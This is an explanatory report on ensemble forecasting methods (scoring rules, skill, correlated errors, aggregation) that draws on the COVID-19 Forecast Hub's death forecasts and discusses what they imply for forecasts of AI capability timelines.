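# Do Combined Forecasts Keep Their Skill Years Ahead? COVID-19 Forecast Hubs and AI Capability Timelines

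## What ensembles, forecast horizons and skill are, and how they are measured

An ensemble forecast combines several forecasts into one, usually by taking their mean or median. The idea is that different forecasters make different mistakes, and some of those mistakes cancel out. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast of next week's hospital admissions has a horizon of about a week, and a forecast made in 2026 about the state of artificial intelligence in 2036 has a horizon of ten years.

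The COVID-19 pandemic produced an unusually well-measured record of ensemble forecasting. Dozens of teams predicted the same numbers every week, a public "hub" combined their predictions, and within weeks anyone could compare the combined forecast's accuracy with that of its members. Debates about AI policy also rely on pooled forecasts, such as surveys of AI researchers and the median answers of forecasting panels, but these often reach years or decades ahead. The advantage of pooling over weeks may not carry over to years. A pandemic hub gets a new outcome from every state every week, whereas an AI system does a particular job for the first time only once. The process being forecast also changes over such long periods, since the methods and money that drive AI in 2030 may not be those of 2026. The pandemic record is also more mixed than its reputation suggests. The ensemble did well for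 deaths, but forecasts of cases were so unreliable that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped publishing them in December 2021.

### How a forecast hub works

A forecast hub is a public repository where many teams file predictions of the same quantities in the same format. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the American hub, which the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. Any team could take part, whatever its method or background, if its file passed automatic format checks. By May 2022 the hub held more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models. Hubs have since spread to many other pathogens and settings, according to *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026).

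Every file carried a public time stamp, and teams had to submit within two days of the forecast's date (the hub accepted some late files until January 2021), so nobody could improve a prediction unnoticed after seeing the data. The hub also asked for unconditional forecasts, which can always be checked against the outcome, rather than scenario projections. A projection describes what would happen under some assumption, such as half the population getting a vaccine by June, and the outcome doesn't test it if the assumption fails. In practice the distinction was not always clear, because most models had assumptions about policy and behavior built in.

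Each submission is a table. Each row gives the forecast date, the target (say, new deaths two weeks ahead), the end date of the target week, a place, a probability level and a value, called a quantile. At level 0.9, the team gives the outcome a 90 percent chance of being at or below that value. For deaths, teams could submit 23 quantiles, from level 0.01 to level 0.99, at horizons of up to 20 weeks. For cases, the hub accepted forecasts for more than 3,000 counties, so it limited teams to seven quantiles and eight weeks to keep the volume manageable.

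Pairs of quantiles form prediction intervals. The values at levels 0.1 and 0.9 are the ends of the central 80 percent interval, and the full set of 23 quantiles gives a median and eleven intervals of different widths. The format doesn't describe the shape of the distribution beyond the outermost quantiles, and it can't record that if Texas turns out worse than expected, Florida probably will too.

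The hub built its ensemble one quantile level at a time. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) reports that the hub first took the unweighted mean of all the teams' values at each level, then switched to the median in late July 2020. The choice matters when one team's value is far from the rest. If three teams put their 0.9 quantile at 120, 130 and 200, the mean is 150 and the median is 130. If the third team had entered 2,000 by mistake, the median would still be 130.

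### Calibration, coverage and proper scores

A forecast in this form can be off-center, or it can show too much or too little uncertainty. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. If a team gives 80 percent intervals for the 50 states, about 40 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only 25 do, the team was overconfident.

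A forecaster can easily get the right coverage with uninformative forecasts. One who gave an interval from zero to a billion four times out of five, and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time, would have 80 percent coverage but provide no information. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore sets the goal of making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

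A proper score rolls the two demands into one number, in such a way that honesty is the best policy. Write $S(F,y)$ for the penalty when the forecast is $F$ and the outcome is $y$, so that lower is better. The score is proper if a forecaster who really believes the distribution $Q$ cannot expect to do better by reporting anything else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,[S(Q,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,[S(F,y)] \quad \text{for every } F.$$

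It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $F=Q$. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.)

Until its 2018/19 edition, the CDC's influenza forecasting contest, FluSight, gave credit for the probability a forecaster placed near the outcome as well as exactly on it, to reward forecasts that were close enough to be useful. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this score is improper, meaning that a forecaster could sometimes gain by reporting something other than an honest belief.

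### The weighted interval score

The score that Bracher and colleagues recommend for hub forecasts is the weighted interval score, or WIS, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on disease forecasting from wastewater, calls the de facto standard in the field. It starts from the score for one interval. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper ends of a central prediction interval with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 0.2$ for an 80 percent interval. Then

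$$IS_\alpha(F,y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the width of the interval, which the forecaster pays for every time. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the interval, and they grow with the size of the miss. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

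$$WIS(F,y) = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left( w_0\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, IS_{\alpha_k}(F,y) \right), \qquad w_0=\tfrac12,\quad w_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}.$$

The full hub format has $K=11$. One interval is enough to see how it works.

Suppose a forecast of weekly deaths has a median of 100 and an 80 percent interval from 80 to 120. Here $K=1$, the weight on the interval is 0.1 and the factor in front is $1/1.5$. If 110 people die, the median is off by 10, which contributes $0.5\times10=5$. The outcome is inside the interval, so the interval score is the interval's width, 40, which contributes $0.1\times40=4$. The total is $(5+4)/1.5=6$.

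If 150 people die, the median is off by 50 and contributes 25. The interval score is now $40 + 10\times30 = 340$, because the outcome is 30 above the upper end and $2/\alpha$ is 10. That contributes 34, and the total is $59/1.5\approx39.3$. The table breaks down the scores and adds two forecasts with the same median, one with a wider interval and one that is only a point forecast.

| Forecast (median 100) | Outcome | From median error | From width | From the miss | WIS |
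|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 110 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 80 to 120 | 150 | 16.7 | 2.7 | 20.0 | 39.3 |
| 60 to 140 | 110 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 8.7 |
| 60 to 140 | 150 | 16.7 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 28.7 |
| 100 exactly | 110 | 3.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 100 exactly | 150 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The penalty for missing the interval is largest in the second row, where it makes up 20 of the 39.3 points. The wider forecast scores 2.7 points worse in the quiet week and more than 10 points better in the bad one. For the point forecast with no interval, the WIS is the absolute error, 10 or 50.

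Raising the upper end of an 80 percent interval by one death always adds 1 to the interval score, but it also takes off 10 if the outcome lands above the interval. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a one-in-ten chance of an outcome above the interval, so the best upper end is the forecaster's true 0.9 quantile. The same argument puts the lower end at the 0.1 quantile. The score is called proper because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe. It works the same way whether a computer model or a person made the forecast. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* applies it to people's own predictions, which is useful here because many AI forecasts are human judgments.

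The WIS penalizes a forecast less for a wildly surprising outcome than the main alternative, the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, $F$ with a mean of 60 and $G$ with a mean of 80 and a somewhat narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. $F$ does better on the logarithmic score because its fatter tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. $G$ does better on the WIS, where lower is better, because its quantiles were closer to 190. It scores 88.9 against 105.3 for $F$, according to figures later published in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). $G$ was arguably more useful for planning hospital beds. But Bracher and colleagues say the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences, which is plausibly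 true of some questions about AI.

The WIS is also in the units of the quantity being forecast, here deaths. An average over many forecasts therefore depends more heavily on large states and weeks with many deaths, and on long horizons, where errors tend to be bigger. Bracher and colleagues advise looking at the scores separately by horizon, which is necessary for judging whether an advantage lasts as the horizon grows.

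### Accuracy and skill

A low error score may mean that the forecaster is good or that the task is easy. *Forecast verification*, a website that meteorologists maintain, distinguishes accuracy from skill. Accuracy is how close a forecast came to the truth, and skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no expertise. In a desert, anyone can predict tomorrow's weather accurately by saying it will be the same as today's, so a forecaster who only matches that rule has no skill.

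The reference forecast is the baseline. The COVID-19 hub used a no-change baseline: its median for every future week was the latest week's count, with a spread around it based on past week-to-week changes. For a score like the WIS, where a perfect forecast gets zero, skill at a given horizon $h$ is

$$\text{skill}(h) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean WIS of the forecast at } h}{\text{mean WIS of the baseline at } h}.$$

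Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative number means worse.

Accuracy and skill can move in opposite directions as the horizon grows. Suppose a model has a mean WIS of 20 at one week ahead and 45 at four weeks, while the no-change baseline has 25 and 75. The model's error has more than doubled, but its skill has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 because the baseline's error has tripled. The hub's death forecasts show this pattern. Skill can't keep rising forever, though. At a long enough horizon, a forecaster may know nothing useful that the baseline leaves out, and skill then falls back to zero whether or not the raw error keeps growing.

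Hub evaluations usually report the ratio in the formula, called relative WIS, rather than the skill itself. A model with a relative WIS below 1 beats the baseline. Evaluators have to adjust the ratio because a team that skipped the hardest weeks would otherwise look better than it was. They compare every pair of models on the forecasts both made, take the geometric mean of each model's score ratios, and rescale the results so that the baseline gets 1.

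Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster rewarded for skill can sometimes gain by reporting something other than their true belief. For one common skill score for yes-or-no events, the gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This is probably a minor problem for a hub with thousands of outcomes, but a larger one for a contest with five questions about AI. Such a contest would do better to reward the underlying score and calculate skill afterward.

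The choice of baseline matters even more for AI, because many measures of AI progress grow by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount. For example, if a measure stands at 100 and has been doubling every year, a forecaster might predict that it will reach 600 in three years. If the outcome is 900, the forecaster misses by 300. A no-change baseline stays at 100 and misses by 800, so the forecaster looks very skilled. But a trend baseline, which assumes the recent growth rate will continue, gives 800 and misses by only 100. The forecaster's error is three times as large, so the same forecast shows no skill against this baseline.

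### Level questions and date questions

Forecasts of AI capabilities answer two kinds of question. A level question asks how high some measure will be on a given date. For example, how long, in human working time, are the software tasks that the best AI model will complete with a 50 percent success rate on December 31, 2028? METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calls this length a "time horizon". This report calls it "METR task length" to avoid confusion with the forecast horizon, which is unrelated. A date question asks when something will happen. For example, in what year will an AI system first do all the work of a software engineer without human help?

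For a measure that never falls, such as the best result so far, the two forms are two views of one forecast. Let $M(t)$ be the level at time $t$ and $T_L$ the first date on which it reaches a threshold $L$. Then

$$P(T_L \le t) = P(M(t) \ge L),$$

so anyone who has stated level forecasts for every date has also, implicitly, stated when each threshold will fall. The sizes of the errors do not match, however. If a measure doubles every six months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of four corresponds to a date that is one year late. If it doubles every two years, the same fourfold error corresponds to a date four years late. A panel can look badly wrong on levels and nearly right on dates, or the reverse, with the same beliefs.

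Many date questions have no agreed measure behind them, and people can dispute whether the event has happened. Date questions also fit poorly with the hub's way of scoring. A level question fixes its horizon in advance, so researchers can collect all the two-year forecasts and compare their WIS with a baseline's. In a date question, the forecaster is trying to predict the horizon itself, and until the event occurs the only observation is "not yet", which calls for a different kind of scoring.

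## What averaging forecasts removes and what it leaves

The squared error of the mean of several forecasts is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds at any horizon and for forecasters of any quality. But the improvement can be large or tiny, depending on how much of their error the forecasters share.

### The error of the mean

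Suppose three teams forecast 80, 100 and 150 deaths for next week, so the mean forecast is 110. If 120 people die, the teams miss by 40, 20 and 30, but the mean misses by only 10 because the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome and their errors partly cancel. If 200 people die, the teams miss by 120, 100 and 50, and the mean misses by 90. All three forecasts are too low, so their errors don't cancel, and the third team beats the mean.

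For the general rule, let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the forecasts, $\bar x$ their mean and $y$ the outcome. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts, $x_i-y=(x_i-\bar x)+(\bar x-y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the forecasters gives the two squared parts plus a cross term, $2(\bar x-y)$ times the average of $x_i-\bar x$. That average is zero by the definition of a mean, so the cross term vanishes and

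$$(\bar x-y)^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i-y)^2-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i-\bar x)^2 .$$

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this for groups of neural networks, but it holds for any forecasts and for weighted means whose weights sum to one. Wood and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend it to other scores, including the logarithmic score, using the kind of average that suits each score.

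In the example, the spread is 867 however many people die. If 120 people die, the average squared error is 967, and averaging removes 90 percent of it. If 200 die, the average squared error is 8,967, and averaging removes only 10 percent.

Anyone can calculate the spread before the outcome arrives, but Krogh and Vedelsby point out that it is only a partial measure of uncertainty. The average squared error can never be smaller than the spread, so strong disagreement means that the typical member is far off. Forecasters who agree closely may still all have made the same mistake. Adding disagreement for its own sake does not help either. A fourth team forecasting 500 deaths would greatly increase the spread, but it would also move the mean to 207.5, a much worse forecast if 120 people die.

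### Shared error and individual error

The identity describes one outcome. To find out how much averaging helps in general, write each forecaster's error as $c+u_i$. The shared error $c$ is the same for everyone, perhaps because they all relied on the same faulty data. The individual error $u_i$ is peculiar to one forecaster and unrelated to anyone else's. Suppose for simplicity that errors average out to zero over many outcomes, that each forecaster's error has variance $s^2$, and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation $r$. Then the shared error has variance $rs^2$ and the individual error has variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging $N$ forecasts leaves $c$ as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by $N$:

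$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x-y)=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

If the errors were uncorrelated, the variance would be $s^2/N$. Setting $s^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ equal to the expression above gives the effective number of forecasters, the number of independent ones whose mean would be equally accurate:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}.$$

Forty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of $r=0.5$ are worth $40/20.5$, or about two, independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters can't raise this number above $1/r$, which is two here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analyzed such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them remarkably low.

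"Independent" in this sense describes errors and has little to do with whether the forecasters talked to each other. Two people who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same paper or extended the same trend line. (Dependence among the outcomes is a separate problem, which affects how much a track record can prove.)

Economists have enough outcomes to measure $r$. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists for quarterly predictions since 1968. They drew thousands of random groups of each size and calculated the mean squared error of each group's average forecast. The estimated correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on the horizon, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five forecasters therefore cut the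 mean squared error by only 13 to 16 percent for growth and 28 to 34 percent for inflation. Going from five to fifteen cut it by about another two or three percentage points for growth and about five for inflation. Diebold and colleagues also prove that the formula holds even when forecasters differ in accuracy and some pairs' errors are more correlated than others. If the formula uses the average error variance, and $r$ is the average covariance divided by that variance, it gives the expected mean squared error for a randomly chosen group.

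The correlations in that survey hardly depend on the horizon. They are a little higher at two quarters than at one, then stay about level through four. This is some evidence that a longer horizon alone does not make forecasters' errors more alike, though a year is not very far ahead.

AI systems also make forecasts that resemble each other. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, ran five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions about events in 2025, then tried every permitted way of dividing a team of five forecasts among the models. The best team used four of them. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose predictions were much closer to each other, lowered the score by less than 0.1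 point. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team on the same questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes of these drops mean little. But their ranking is what the correlation formula would predict.

### An example at several horizons

Take a measure of AI capability that grows by doubling, and count errors in doublings, so that a forecast that is too low by a factor of four has an error of two. Imagine 25 forecasters whose individual errors have a standard deviation of one doubling at every horizon, perhaps because they interpret the current evidence differently. They also share an error in the growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings a year. After $h$ years, the shared error has grown to $0.3h$ doublings. Defining typical error as the square root of the mean squared error, the typical errors are

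$$\text{one forecaster: }\sqrt{1+(0.3h)^2},\qquad \text{mean of 25: }\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{25}+(0.3h)^2}.$$

At three months, the shared error is 0.075. Averaging reduces the typical error by 79 percent, from 1.00 to 0.21, and the 25 forecasters are equivalent to about 22 independent ones. At four years, the shared error is 1.2. Averaging reduces the typical error by 22 percent, from 1.56 to 1.22, and the same 25 forecasters are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Recruiting 2,500 forecasters instead of 25 would reduce the error only to 1.20.

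The example assumes that all 25 forecasters make the same mistake about growth, so it doesn't show that averaging stops working at long horizons in general. Suppose each forecaster also has an error of their own in the growth rate, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings a year. The table compares the two panels.

| Horizon | Shared growth error only: one forecaster | Mean of 25 | Cut | With disagreement about growth: one forecaster | Mean of 25 | Cut |
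|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.00 | 0.21 | 79% | 1.01 | 0.22 | 79% |
| 1 year | 1.04 | 0.36 | 65% | 1.20 | 0.38 | 68% |
| 2 years | 1.17 | 0.63 | 46% | 1.67 | 0.68 | 60% |
| 4 years | 1.56 | 1.22 | 22% | 2.86 | 1.31 | 54% |
| 10 years | 3.16 | 3.01 | 5% | 6.78 | 3.24 | 52% |

In the second panel, the benefit levels off at about 52 percent because the shared and individual errors grow together. With no shared error, the benefit would be 80 percent at every horizon. So a longer horizon reduces the benefit only if shared error grows faster than individual error.

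The second panel benefits more from averaging because its individual forecasters are worse, which leaves more error to remove. Its mean forecast is still slightly worse than the first panel's (1.31 against 1.22 at four years). A large improvement over the typical member therefore doesn't show that the combined forecast is good, which is one reason to compare it with a baseline as well.

It's hard to know in advance which panel a real group of AI forecasters resembles. The spread of their forecasts shows how large their individual errors are, but their shared error can be measured only once outcomes are known, and one outcome is not enough to distinguish a lasting shared bias from bad luck.

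### Mean or median

The median protects against extreme or mistyped values but is somewhat less accurate than the mean when there are none. If individual errors are normally distributed, the median of 25 forecasts has about one and a half times the variance of the mean, not counting the shared error. At three months, using the median would raise the first panel's typical error from 0.21 to about 0.26. At four years, it makes almost no difference because most of the error is shared, and neither method removes shared error.

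The median also lacks the mean's guarantee of doing at least as well as the average member. If two forecasters say 0, a third says 10, and the outcome is 10, the median misses by 10, while the members miss by 6.7 on average. The mean also misses by 6.7. The mean's guarantee carries over to the weighted interval score if a hub averages its members' quantiles at each level, because the penalty at each level is a convex function of the forecast value. A hub that takes the median instead could, in principle, do worse than its average member.

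### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Combining whole distributions requires a further choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. One can average the probabilities that forecasters give to an outcome at or below a fixed value, such as 110 deaths. Or one can average the values (quantiles) they give for a fixed probability level, such as 0.9, as the COVID-19 hub did at first. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that both methods give the same mean, but averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution.

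Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, illustrate this with two normal forecasts, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Averaging the quantiles gives another normal distribution, with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. Its 80 percent interval runs from about 100 to 120. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two humps, one near each forecast, and the variance is

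$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\tfrac12(10^2+5^2)}_{\text{average variance}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(10^2+10^2)}_{\text{variance of the means}}=162.5 .$$

The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 12.7 and an 80 percent interval from about 92 to 124. Its stated uncertainty includes the disagreement between the forecasters, which averaging quantiles would cancel out.

Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities should depend on why forecasters disagree. Averaging the noise away makes sense if they are all describing the same future with some random noise, but not if they hold rival theories and one of them is right. They tested this with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000, using four models to predict the total number of cases over a year. Some models assumed that immunity fades, allowing people to catch the disease again, and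 others assumed that it lasts. Averaging quantiles gave a large probability to intermediate totals that neither theory predicted, and averaging probabilities scored better for 84 percent of the simulated outcomes. The models also predicted the height of the epidemic's peak, which comes before immunity has time to fade, so they differed mainly in their estimates of how fast the disease spreads. For peak height, averaging quantiles scored better in 54 percent of cases, and in 71 percent when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates.

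A forecast of AI progress could easily resemble the first case. If half of a panel expects a milestone around 2030 and the other half expects it around 2060, averaging quantiles puts the combined forecast around 2045, a date nobody on the panel considers likely.

The better-calibrated method also depends on the forecasters. Averaging probabilities makes the result too wide when well-calibrated forecasters disagree, but the extra width can correct for overconfidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler found that averaging quantiles did better on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that the averaged quantiles failed a standard statistical test of calibration in 28 of them. The economists probably shared more information than the experts in those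 studies, since they worked from the same official statistics. In Howerton and colleagues' test, the simulated outcomes always fell within the range of assumptions that the models covered, but neither method can restore a possibility that every forecaster leaves out.

Taking medians mostly avoids the choice between combining probabilities and combining quantiles. Hora and colleagues (2013) show in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that, under certain conditions, the median of the probabilities and the median of the quantiles give the same distribution.

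### Extremizing

Averaging has a different weakness when the forecasts are probabilities of a yes-or-no event rather than quantiles. The average can never be higher than the highest probability or lower than the lowest, even if each forecaster has separate evidence pointing the same way. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise and does little to combine what different people know.

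Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a flip come up heads, and each correctly gives a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If both saw the same flip, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips, it is 4/5, because each head doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1 and then to 4:1. Both forecasts are 2/3 in either case, so nobody could choose the right answer from the forecasts alone.

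Extremizing is the practice of pushing a pooled probability away from 50 percent to make up for this. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, average the logarithms of the odds and multiply the result by a factor $a$:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

With two coin forecasters, $a=1$ gives 2/3 and $a=2$ gives 4/5. On 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters, this method beat several widely used alternatives. But estimating $a$ requires resolved questions, and a value above 1 makes sense only if the forecasters have enough separate information or are too cautious. If they are overconfident and rely on the same information, extremizing makes the forecast worse.

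Fifty percent may also be the wrong point to extremize from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* for measuring extremeness from the base rate, the probability that everyone would have given without any special information. Their example is rain in Phoenix, which falls on about 10 percent of days. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence each say 30 percent. Each has found a reason to raise the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, almost a fourfold increase. Applying both increases to the base rate gives about 62 percent. Extremizing away from 50 percent would move the forecast below 30 percent, in the wrong direction. For an AI capability that has never existed, forecasters may not agree on the base rate.

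### Equal or trained weights

If some forecasters are better than others, it seems wasteful to give them all the same weight. Bates and Granger worked out the best weights in 1969. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $r$, the first forecast should get the weight

$$w_1=\frac{s_2^2-r s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r s_1s_2},$$

and the second gets the rest. If these numbers are correct, the combination has an error variance no greater than that of the better forecast. Equal weights are optimal when all forecasters have the same error variance and all pairs have the same correlation.

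Yet simple averages often do as well as trained weights. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) examines the usual explanation, that mistakes in estimating the weights add more error than the best weights could remove. For example, let $s_1=1$, $s_2=1.2$ and $r=0.5$. The best weight on the first forecast is 0.68, which gives an error variance of 0.87, only 4 percent lower than the 0.91 from equal weights. If the worse forecaster looks better over a short track record and the weights are reversed, the variance is 1.03, or 13 percent higher than with equal weights. The problem gets worse in larger groups, since the full method for 25 forecasters requires estimates of 325 variances and covariances.

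Anyone who uses trained weights also assumes that the forecasters who did best in the past will do best in the future. A hub that scores dozens of models every week can test this assumption, as the COVID-19 hub did with a trained ensemble. A panel forecasting an AI capability ten years ahead has no ten-year record on that question to train on, and its members' results on short-range questions may be weak evidence of who understands the longer trend.

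## COVID-19 deaths: the ensemble against single models, one to twenty weeks ahead

Between April 2020 and October 2021, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected enough death forecasts to compare its ensemble with 26 single models. The ensemble had the lowest error overall on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, though two single models came within a few percent of it. Some teams also forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead, but the hub's ensemble stopped at four weeks.

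### How the hub tested the forecasts

Climate modelers pioneered the hub approach, and epidemiologists had adapted it for dengue and influenza before the pandemic. In the US hub's first month, according to Cramer and colleagues, its staff downloaded forecasts from teams' public pages and converted them to a common format. From May 2020, teams had to submit their own forecasts. The CDC used the ensemble in its official forecasts. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the agency also set the four-week limit, because forecasts over that range would be useful to health officials and still reasonably reliable.

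*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* is the main study of the death forecasts. It covers 79 weeks and 55 locations (the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, Guam, the US Virgin Islands and the country as a whole). The number of models grew from four at the start to an average of 41 a week in 2021. To qualify for the comparison, a model had to cover at least 25 locations in at least 47 of the 79 weeks and provide all 23 quantiles at each of the first four weekly horizons. Twenty-eight models qualified, including 26 submitted by modeling teams and the hub's own ensemble and no-change baseline.

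The ensemble drew on more models than those 26, because each week it included every model with a complete submission. The hub used the mean of the forecasts for only the first seven weekly ensembles, from early June to mid-July 2020, and the median after that.

The evaluators scored all forecasts against death counts from Johns Hopkins University, as they stood on November 16, 2021. States sometimes reported a backlog of old deaths in a single week, or removed deaths they had counted earlier. The evaluators dropped 11 observations where a correction had made the weekly count negative.

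### The ensemble and its competitors

The table shows the ensemble, its closest competitors, the baseline and two of the weakest models, with scores averaged over the 50 states and all four horizons. A relative WIS below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Outcomes inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
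| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% | 47% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | 0.72 | 82% | 45% |
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 87% | 46% |

The ensemble's error was 0.61 times the baseline's, or 39 percent lower. Seventeen of the 26 team models also beat the baseline. The median team model scored about 0.89 on the same ratio, so the ensemble had roughly 31 percent less error than a typical team model, but only 3 percent less than the best one, which scored 0.63. The evaluators caution that errors varied widely and were correlated across weeks and places, which makes rigorous comparisons difficult. The ensemble's small lead over the best model may be luck.

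The large gap is probably more relevant to someone choosing a forecast in advance, because no model had a track record on COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. A health department that picked a model at random would usually have done much worse than the ensemble, though it would have done almost as well if it had happened to pick UMass-MechBayes.

Most models were overconfident, some of them severely. The ensemble was only slightly overconfident, with 90 percent of outcomes inside its 95 percent intervals. But the figure for the no-change baseline was 88 percent, so good coverage alone was not much of an achievement. The ensemble's advantage came largely from being closer to the outcome, and its point forecasts alone had 34 percent less error than the baseline's. A model can also have good coverage and large errors. The intervals of the model in the table's last row contained the outcome nearly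 as often as the ensemble's did, yet its error was five times the ensemble's, presumably because its misses were enormous.

The evaluators also ranked the models on every forecast, meaning one place, one week and one horizon. The ensemble was the only model that finished in the top half more than 75 percent of the time, but it came first less often than any other model. Both results make sense for a median, which stays near the middle of its members. Some member usually lands closer to the outcome, but which one does so changes from forecast to forecast. Every model came first on some forecasts. JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT tended to finish near the top or near the bottom because they often gave overconfident forecasts, which score well only when they are right.

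The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. Its relative WIS was about 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana, and about 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. The last three had few deaths, and a baseline that repeats last week's count is hard to beat when that count is zero or one.

### Medians, group size and weights

The switch from mean to median protected the ensemble against a few wild forecasts. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's reported deaths spiked sharply. A week later the data providers spread those deaths over earlier dates, but some models had already reacted to the spike, and their forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that means and medians scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly.

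The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered 32 countries from March 2021, had the same problem. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, compared ways of combining its forecasts after the fact. For deaths one week ahead, the equally weighted median had 0.61 times the baseline's error and the equally weighted mean had 1.81 times. The mean's error is guaranteed to be no larger than the average error of its members, but this helps little when a few very bad forecasts make that average large.

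An ensemble can get most of its benefit from a few models. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used European forecasts for five countries to build ensembles of every size from the available models. The typical ensemble improved most between two and four members, after which the gains slowed or stopped. Correlated errors would produce this slowdown. At a correlation of 0.5, four forecasters are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of forecasters can be worth more than two. Larger ensembles also performed more consistently, so the choice of models mattered less. Ensembles that mixed different types of model, such as statistical models and simulations of transmission, did not clearly beat ensembles of a single type. There were few single-type ensembles to compare, so this is weak evidence against diversity.

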